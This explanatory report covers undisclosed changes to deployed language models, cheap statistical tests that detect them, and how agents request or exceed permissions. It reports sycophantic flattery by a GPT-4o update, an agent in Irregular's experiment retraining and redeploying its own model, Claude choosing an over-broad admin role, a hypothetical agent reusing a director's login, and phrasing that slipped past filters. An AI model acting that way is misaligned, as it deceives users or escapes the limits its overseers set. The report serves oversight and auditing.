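The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to pieces of text that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked questions in English got replies with Thai characters in them, and some code contained obvious errors.

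The third fault involved numerical precision. Parts of the calculation that picks the next piece of text used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which piece was most likely, and the calculation sometimes dropped that piece altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

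None of this involved new weights or a new model name, so choosing a fixed snapshot did not protect deployers. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Once Anthropic knew the causes, it disclosed them fairly promptly. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its public status page, announced on 12 September that the company had found the causes and linked to a full technical account on 17 September.

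Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes, one of which contained a bug.

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning budget from high to medium, because long bouts of reasoning made the program appear frozen. Users found the agent less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
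- On 26 March it tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once. Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn, so the agent kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had taken its earlier steps. It became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
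- On 16 April it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and internal use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

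Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls Anthropic "quietly rolling out" the changes that spring. That description is unfair for the first of the three changes, which Anthropic explained in a message inside the product. Anthropic describes no such notice for the other two, and it published its explanation of all three on 23 April.

The problem affected Anthropic's kit for building other agents but not the API. If the developer of the invoice agent had used that kit, the agent could have become forgetful in the last days of March, while a competitor's agent that called the same model through its own scaffold would have worked as before.

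### Deliberate changes that users were not told about

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, under the same name. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI did not intend this effect. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provisionally attributes the effect to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like agreement. OpenAI believes the adjustments together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

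Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But the formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

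OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes contained too little detail. It published a detailed explanation on 2 May. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. An agent with the same fault might too readily believe a supplier who insists that his new bank details are genuine.

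Changing the system prompt can alter an agent's behaviour just as sharply, without any training. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed it first, according to Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI acknowledged that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and said it violated company policy.

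According to xAI, someone made the change deliberately but without the company's authorisation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that this person got around xAI's process for reviewing prompts, and that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see the official wording, but it is less useful against an employee who bypasses review unless somebody also checks that the published prompt is the one in use.

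### A limit disclosed in a 319-page document

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with filters for several kinds of request. When a filter flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, for example, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Another filter covered work on building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. The system card, a safety document published with the model, disclosed that users could not see when this filter took effect.

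Fable 5 itself still answered those requests, but Anthropic weakened its answers by methods such as rewriting the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports instead that the requests silently went to a less capable model. Anthropic's original card rules this out, since it said, as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The current card, revised on 11 June, no longer contains the passage, but confirms that the first version of this safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

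After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic announced on 10 June that flagged requests of this kind would also go to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. Until then, it had secretly weakened its answers to these requests, while openly rerouting others. It began rerouting these requests only when it stopped concealing how it handled them, although some reports describe the rerouting as secret.

The limit was part of Fable from its release, so it was not strictly an update, and anyone who read the card could learn of it. But a user who received a weakened answer could not tell that it had been weakened. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Some critics thought the true share was much higher, but they could not check because the filter was invisible.

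Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hampering others. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to restrict the model openly, but criticises the limit that Anthropic disclosed only in the system card. Making the filter visible addresses the complaint about disclosure but not Howard's.

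### Drift without an update

An agent's behaviour can also change when no provider or developer has altered anything. The most common reason is probably its memory. For example, a clerk might tell the invoice agent to skip the order check for one supplier because the order is late reaching the system. The scaffold saves a note of this and, weeks later, includes it in the text the agent receives for another invoice, so the agent skips the check again. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Shared records worked in a similar way in Vaid's experiments, where agents learned to cheat from them.

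An agent's behaviour can also change because its data or tools change. A supplier might move the total to another part of the invoice, or the bank's payment tool might start returning dates with the month first. The model is the same, but the new input leads to a different result. The accounts department may be unable to tell this drift from a silent update.

An agent with enough access can even replace its own model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), by the security company Irregular, describes a controlled experiment that tested this. One open-weights model powered both a coding agent and an application that turned plain English into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. At first the application got every test query wrong, since no model had seen the language. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect answers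 and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training.

The agent had access to the application's code, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new model. It concluded that the model was the problem, trained it further and deployed the result. The application and all future copies of the agent then ran on the altered model.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining and replacing the model when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when the application's code had an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it without any hint in the task, though they did not always complete the replacement. The side effects are more worrying than the repair itself. Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and that the training could remove a refusal the model had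 learned. Both changes spread to every service that used the model.

Irregular's experiment gave the agent every permission it needed. An agent that uses a model through an API cannot reach the weights, so the manufacturer in our example is safe from this danger. A company that runs one open-weights model for many purposes, to save money or keep its data in-house, is closer to the experiment. Training a model and installing one are both ordinary engineering work, so a company may permit each without having decided that an agent may combine them.

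### Why providers keep quiet

A provider cannot announce a fault it has not found, so the debate over accidental changes is mostly about how soon a provider should disclose them once complaints arrive. Providers have given several reasons for not announcing deliberate changes.

OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update because the change seemed too small to mention. Providers adjust their systems constantly, and if they announced every adjustment, the few that matter would be hard to notice. But OpenAI's own tests had failed to show that this change mattered. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. A deployer can often judge better than the provider whether a change is small, because it knows what its agent does. For example, a shorter style of answer may please most users but break one company's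 payment process.

A better reason not to require advance notice is that some repairs are urgent. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, and a rule requiring a week's notice would have left people with the sycophantic version for another week. Providers should still publish a line about an urgent repair when they make it, as Anthropic did on its status page while dealing with the faults of 2025.

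The most serious reason for keeping a filter invisible is security. An attacker can see which requests set off a visible filter and reword them until one gets through. Anthropic argued that an invisible filter is harder to probe, so it can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms for honest users. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company called the choice of an invisible filter "the wrong tradeoff" but maintained that visible filters would cause more false alarms until it improved them. Some researchers were already joking about the odd phrasing that got their work past Fable's filters.

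thezvi accepts this reasoning and still thinks the invisible filter was a bad mistake, because of its effect on everybody it did not touch. If users know that some answers are secretly worse, they will suspect sabotage whenever an answer looks odd. He would rather have a visible filter that triggers ten times as often, since the worst outcome is then an answer from Opus 4.8. He also points out that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways that users cannot see, so the critics were objecting to a matter of degree.

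A deployer that tests a snapshot also tests the habits trained into it, but a filter that acts only on certain requests may not trigger until the agent is in use. Such a filter is therefore comparable to training only up to a point.

The case against invisible limits is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because an agent usually bases its next step on the answer it receives, while a person can doubt a poor answer and ask again. Under the revised rules, Fable's API by default blocks a flagged request and returns the reason, so a scaffold can stop the task and call in a person. If the provider silently weakens the answer instead, the scaffold receives what looks like an ordinary proposal and carries it out.

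## What providers disclose about updates, and how outsiders detect changes

A manufacturer whose invoice agent starts behaving oddly can read the provider's release notes, or test the model and compare its answers with older ones. Release notes may explain what changed, but they include only what the provider chose to publish. Testing can detect unannounced changes, though it rarely reveals their cause.

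### What providers publish

The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) rates how openly companies document changes to models already in use. It covers nine providers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI.

The scorecard has 29 questions about each provider, including whether a customer can pin an exact version of a model, how much notice the provider gives before it retires one, and whether its contract lets outsiders test the model and publish the results. The maximum score is 37 points, or 35 for a provider without a chatbot of its own.

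One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to the APIs, and logged more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not rescore the providers, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The paper is also inconsistent in at least one place, giving both three and four as the number of providers that document behaviour changes in existing versions.

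The average score was 16.4 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's score was low partly because it restricted access to its API for some of the study. A low score means the rater found little public evidence, and a company may keep better records internally than it publishes.

| What the rater looked for | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
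| Public release notes | 8 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to fix a snapshot | 5 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to the safety evaluation of the model behind it | 0 |

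Providers announce new models and prices more reliably than they announce changes to models that customers already use. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot runs the chatbot, so a company that reads about a fault in ChatGPT cannot tell whether its own agent has the same fault. Only Mistral lists changes to its chatbot in its developer notes.

Customers who use a model through a host may need different notices from the developer's own customers. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed the model until 10 September. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model.

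*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a broader survey, suggests that developers have become less open. Their average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the fall may be due to the questions and companies added in the 2025 edition.

### The link between an evaluation and the model in use

Most providers test their models for safety and publish figures, but outsiders lack a chain of custody, a checkable link between the system the provider evaluated and the one it now serves. Abraham and Bucknall illustrate this with GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in their sample. An auditor might want to know whether the safety results OpenAI published for GPT-5 apply to the model that answered a request this morning.

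1. The auditor opens the system card, which runs to about forty pages and contains results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". These are names for families of models that OpenAI updates over time.
2. She turns to the API, which offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI did not specify in the card which snapshot produced the results, so the chain breaks here.
3. If OpenAI had named the snapshot, she would still need to confirm that this morning's answer came from it, with the same system prompt and filters. The API returns a model name with each answer, but she has only OpenAI's word that the name is right.
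4. She also wants to know which rules on acceptable use applied to the tested model. OpenAI's policies cover the whole service and do not refer to particular snapshots.

Anthropic gets partly past the second step. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But for some dangerous abilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is cautious, but the score may not describe the model that customers use. No provider offers a way past the third step.

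Abraham and Bucknall argue that providers could build most of this link with existing technology, because the hosting service Replicate already does so. Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing even one digit of the file will almost certainly change the hash. An evaluator can therefore record the hash with the test results, and a customer can later request the version that was tested. Replicate treats a retrained model, a bug fix or an updated software component as a new version, since any of them can affect behaviour, and it keeps the old versions available.

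A provider that keeps its model weights secret could also publish a hash of its files, because nobody can work out the weights from a hash. The hash would have to cover the system prompt and filters too, or those could change while the hash stayed the same.

Customers can run what Replicate calls its "official models" without specifying a version, which leaves them no hash to compare. Even with a hash, customers have to trust Replicate to run the named version, because they cannot see what is running on the server. The hash does make a false statement about the model easier to define and perhaps to punish.

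### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can check a provider's account of its updates by comparing the model's answers from two periods. Because an unchanged model often answers the same question in different ways, testers collect many answers from each period and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer was as likely in one period as in the other. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a limit set in advance, often 5%, the tester concludes that something has changed. The power of a test is the share of real changes that it detects.

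Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this idea to language models. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same piece of text. To compare two sets of answers, they added the average similarity within the first set to the average within the second, and subtracted twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose answers within each set match at 30 positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 22. The result is 30 + 30 − 44 = 16, whereas two sets from an unchanged model would give roughly zero.

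With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to compare 31 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) with the weights Meta had published for its Llama models, and 11 differed. Those services have since moved on to other models, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Only two of the nine companies tested had disclosed any technique that would alter the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues declare this interest and say that no company saw the results before publication.

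Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write fictional reviews and news stories, then compared other features of the text, such as emotional tone and variety of words. Both methods need a fair amount of text, so repeating them every hour is expensive.

### Tracking the probabilities behind one word

Some services return the answer along with the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model gave to possible next pieces of text. These log probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone. If the chance that a model begins its reply with "Hello" falls from 61% to 50%, most replies will look the same, but the log probability will drop from −0.50 to −0.70.

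*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a very cheap test that uses log probabilities to detect model changes. Log probabilities vary a little even when the model has not changed, partly because a server handles each request alongside others, so the test has to separate real changes from noise.

1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one piece of text in reply, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Services return between five and twenty of them.
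2. Repeat this until there are *N* responses from each of the two periods. If a candidate is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. For each candidate, average the log probability over the first period (*a*) and over the second (*b*).
4. Take the size of the gap between *a* and *b* for each candidate, ignoring its sign, and average these gaps over all *n* candidates: *S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*.
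5. Mix all the responses together, deal them at random into two groups of *N*, and calculate *S* again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test. If the model has not changed, shuffling the dates on the responses should make little difference. Here is an example with two candidates and three responses from each day.

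| | Log probability of "Hello" | Log probability of "It" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's responses | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22 |
| Monday's average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Friday's responses | −0.70, −0.69, −0.71 | −0.90, −0.92, −0.88 |
| Friday's average | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.30 |

*S* is the average of the two gaps, 0.25. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three. The actual split gives 0.25, as does the same split with Monday and Friday swapped. The other 18 give at most 0.11. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is above the usual 5% limit even though the change is obvious. Three responses from each day can never be enough, because even a wider gap could not lower the p-value. With ten from each day, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the p-value can fall to about one in 92,000.

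Retraining or compressing a model usually alters weights throughout it, which slightly shifts its answers even to unrelated prompts. A prompt containing only the letter "x" can therefore reveal a change in how the model does mathematics. Longer prompts improved the test's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weights models. They trained some a little further, added random noise to others, and deleted some of the weights in the rest. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The cost is for collecting one answer to each prompt every hour for a year, at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

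| Method | What it sends | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clear. Log probability tracking's lead in accuracy over the small benchmark is less certain, because the margins of error overlap. Chauvin and colleagues also deliberately included very small changes among their altered models, which puts model equality testing at a disadvantage. It could reliably detect deleted weights only when about half were gone, whereas log probability tracking detected the loss of one in a thousand. All three methods had trouble detecting retraining with LoRA, a common technique that changes a model very little.

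### Watching real services

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints run by ten companies. An hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

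They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in open-weights models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the original. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14.

The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. No company confirmed a particular change, so the 37 are still only suspected, although the strict rule makes it unlikely that many were noise.

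### Services that return only text

Most services do not return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many providers, only 23% returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a method that doesn't need them. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the software adds when it picks each piece of text. Suppose only two candidates matter, and their scores from the model differ by *d*. At temperature *T*, the chance of picking the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

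If two candidates' scores tie, each comes up half the time at any temperature. If an update then moves the scores apart by just 0.01, the favoured candidate's chance rises to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so an answer that used to vary is now almost always the same. A prompt without a tie wouldn't reveal a small update, because at low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after it.

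The tester therefore has to find prompts that produce a tie, by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Rounding and small differences between runs make such prompts common enough to find, even though exact ties should be extremely rare. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 low-priced endpoints. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check needs only three new answers per prompt.

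On altered models like those in the earlier study, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that uses only text output reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a trial on 53 commercial endpoints, checked daily for 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public release notes about redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to a newer, larger one. Although this update was announced, the match is good evidence that the method works. None of the 37 changes suspected earlier had such confirmation.

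Some services also hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The method requires the first word the model produces, so it failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that do this.

Customers who buy access through a reseller may be paying for one model and getting a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and these preferences differ from one model to another. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set from the official service. For each of the four models on which the researchers measured cost, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

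### What an alarm means

A change that sets off an alarm may be harmless. At one host that Chauvin and colleagues watched, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek's model the same but told it to answer in lower case, and the test almost always reported a mismatch. That is a false alarm for a customer checking whether a reseller is cheating, but it may matter to the owner of an invoice agent, because a new instruction from the host can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a new model can.

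Making a test tolerate harmless differences also makes it less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated a provider that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model. When the researchers adjusted model equality testing to accept the range of settings that honest providers use, it never detected the substitution with 200 requests.

Their own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. It then discounts any shift that affects all the answers equally and counts the answers that still look out of place. It detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, and its false-alarm rate on endpoints that served the advertised model was at most 6.9%. But it detected nothing in one trial where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It also needs a copy of the advertised model's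 weights, so it cannot check closed models such as Claude.

Even a genuine change in the model may not matter for an agent's work. The manufacturer cannot tell from a changed reply to "x" whether its agent will still check bank details before it pays. The tests can also miss changes that do matter. Anthropic's hidden filter on Claude Fable 5 acted only on requests about building frontier models, so sending "x" would not have triggered it. The forgetfulness in Claude Code came from software outside the API, so no test of the API could have found it. When Anthropic's servers began to misroute 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have had only about a one-in-six chance per day of having any request misrouted.

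A clean result is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing on unofficial resellers, cautions against treating a pass as proof, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the monitor's prompts and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, since getting caught would damage the provider's reputation more than the undisclosed update would.

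The tests do not identify the cause of a change either. New weights, a different graphics chip and an edited system prompt can all trigger the same alert. Chauvin and colleagues consider this acceptable because any lasting change can spoil a scientific experiment, and they see their test as a cheap way to tell when a fuller investigation is needed. A deployer would then rerun its own tests on typical tasks. Because the test costs only fourteen cents a year, it is worth running even if it is sometimes wrong, provided the follow-up tests are not too expensive.

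A provider could remove much of the doubt by attaching a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced each answer. However, Chauvin and colleagues note that generating one proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Schemes that require less computation also need the provider's cooperation.

### Whether outsiders may test

Providers can use their software or contracts to make it harder for outsiders to test their models. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens (pieces of text) per answer from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Whatever the reason, the rule blocks the single-token version of log probability tracking on OpenRouter. A tester could request 16 tokens and ignore 15, but this would raise the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

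Contracts may be a greater obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms are the most explicit, forbidding use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Yet Cohere earned 22 of the 35 points available to it, a slightly larger share than OpenAI, so a company can document its models well and still forbid others to check them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

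The reach of the broader clauses is uncertain. A provider would have little reason to object to a manufacturer checking its own invoice agent, since the manufacturer is not building a rival to Claude. A university group that publishes unflattering comparisons, or a research lab that also trains models, has more reason to worry. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against taking the risk.

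Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour alongside three triggers for mandatory disclosure. It would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall point to similar protections in copyright law and financial regulation, and for whistleblowers.

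How useful this is would depend on the details. A rule against commercial motives could exclude the manufacturer and any auditor it paid, although deployers have the most direct interest in knowing whether a model has changed. If testers had to give notice before a test rather than after it, the provider could prepare. Protection from lawsuits would not oblige providers to return log probabilities, which three-quarters of the endpoints on OpenRouter did not return.

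## How agents ask for, receive and exceed permissions

"Permission-seeking" in AI agents can mean two nearly opposite things. One is an approval request, in which the agent asks a human before it acts. For example, an invoice agent might ask a clerk whether to pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The other is access expansion, in which the agent acquires wider access than the company gave it for the task. The same agent might find the finance director's login in an old email and use it to get past its own spending limit.

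Approval requests are a safeguard because they give a person the chance to stop an action. When an agent expands its access, the risk is that the company loses one of the few forecasts it can make with confidence. The company may not know which steps its agent will take, but it knows that an agent with a £10,000 limit cannot send £500,000, unless the agent can use somebody else's login.

People who tire of approval requests often widen the agent's access to make the requests stop. A provider that trains a model to ask fewer questions may also get one that exceeds its permissions more often.

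### From proposal to payment

Suppose the manufacturer lets its agent pay up to £1,000 without approval, requires a clerk to approve anything above that, and forbids any payment over £10,000. The agent has matched the packaging supplier's £4,200 invoice to an order.

1. The model returns a text that names the payment tool, the supplier, the account and the sum. Nothing has happened yet.
2. The scaffold checks whether the agent may use the payment tool and whether the sum is under £10,000. This is ordinary code, and it gives the same answer every time.
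3. Because the sum is over £1,000, the scaffold pauses the task and sends a clerk an approval request. A good request shows the payee, the account, the matching order and anything that has changed since the last payment.
4. The clerk approves or refuses. The scaffold ties an approval to this exact payment, so a different sum or account would need a new one.
5. The scaffold sends the payment, using the login that the company gave the agent. The bank sees a valid login and a valid instruction.
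6. The scaffold logs the proposal, the rule that applied, the clerk's decision and the bank's reply.

The log is more useful if it also records which version of the rules was in force, as Kaptein and colleagues recommend, because an auditor can then reproduce the decision. The scaffold should generate the log, because the agent's own summary of its work may be wrong.

### Access wider than the task

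Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the access its task requires. Companies often give more access than that by accident, and every check in the list above can then work correctly and still allow an action that nobody intended.

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it work under an employee's login. If that employee is the finance director, the agent can read the payroll and release large payments, neither of which it needs to do. The payroll system checks the director's permissions, so it lets the agent open any file she can, and it logs the access under her name. An investigator may not realise that an agent was involved.

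An agent can also choose access that is too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude picked a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, and an automated check blocked the action. Without the check, the employee might never have noticed, because the broad role would have worked as well as a read-only one.

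Users grant broad access too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets them write standing rules that allow it to run certain commands without asking. By June 2026 about half the active users of its command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules allowed it to run any program written in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers that practically the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

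Steps that the company allows individually can add up to something it would forbid, as in the fraud with the forged email. Limiting payments to accounts in the supplier records does not prevent that fraud if the agent can also edit the records. The company could remove the agent's permission to edit them, but a clerk would then have to do it.

### How often people approve

Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and published a good deal of data to justify the change. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) judges each proposed action instead of the user.

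Users approved 97% of the requests. Earlier in the year, Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported a figure of 93% from another Anthropic study. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests switched off.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that people are careless. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than requests. But people also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing.

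A better measure comes from an experiment with 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research firm. Partway through each tester's programming session, the firm replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its block rate did not vary with the length of the session.

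Having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have added very little. The testers refused six of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. The study also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had an interest in results that supported its new default. But these objections cannot explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, at least for plainly dangerous commands.

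Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from those who don't.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the same research. Experienced users may therefore be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each step. That can suit programming, where a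 person can often undo a bad change, but it is much less suitable for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone objects.

### Asking less often

Frequent requests weaken review because nearly all of them are harmless and look alike. A clerk who has approved 200 good payments has learned that reading the next request closely is probably a waste of time. Approving also lets the work continue, whereas refusing means explaining why and finding another way. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer who gets a lot of context under time pressure may only rubber-stamp the request.

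Suppose the invoice agent asks for approval five times per invoice. At 400 invoices a month, a clerk would get 2,000 requests and, at 30 seconds each, spend nearly 17 hours on them. If the agent asked only when a supplier was new or its bank details had changed, the clerk might get 20 requests. The clerk could then spend five minutes on each, long enough to phone the supplier on a known number, and still finish in under two hours.

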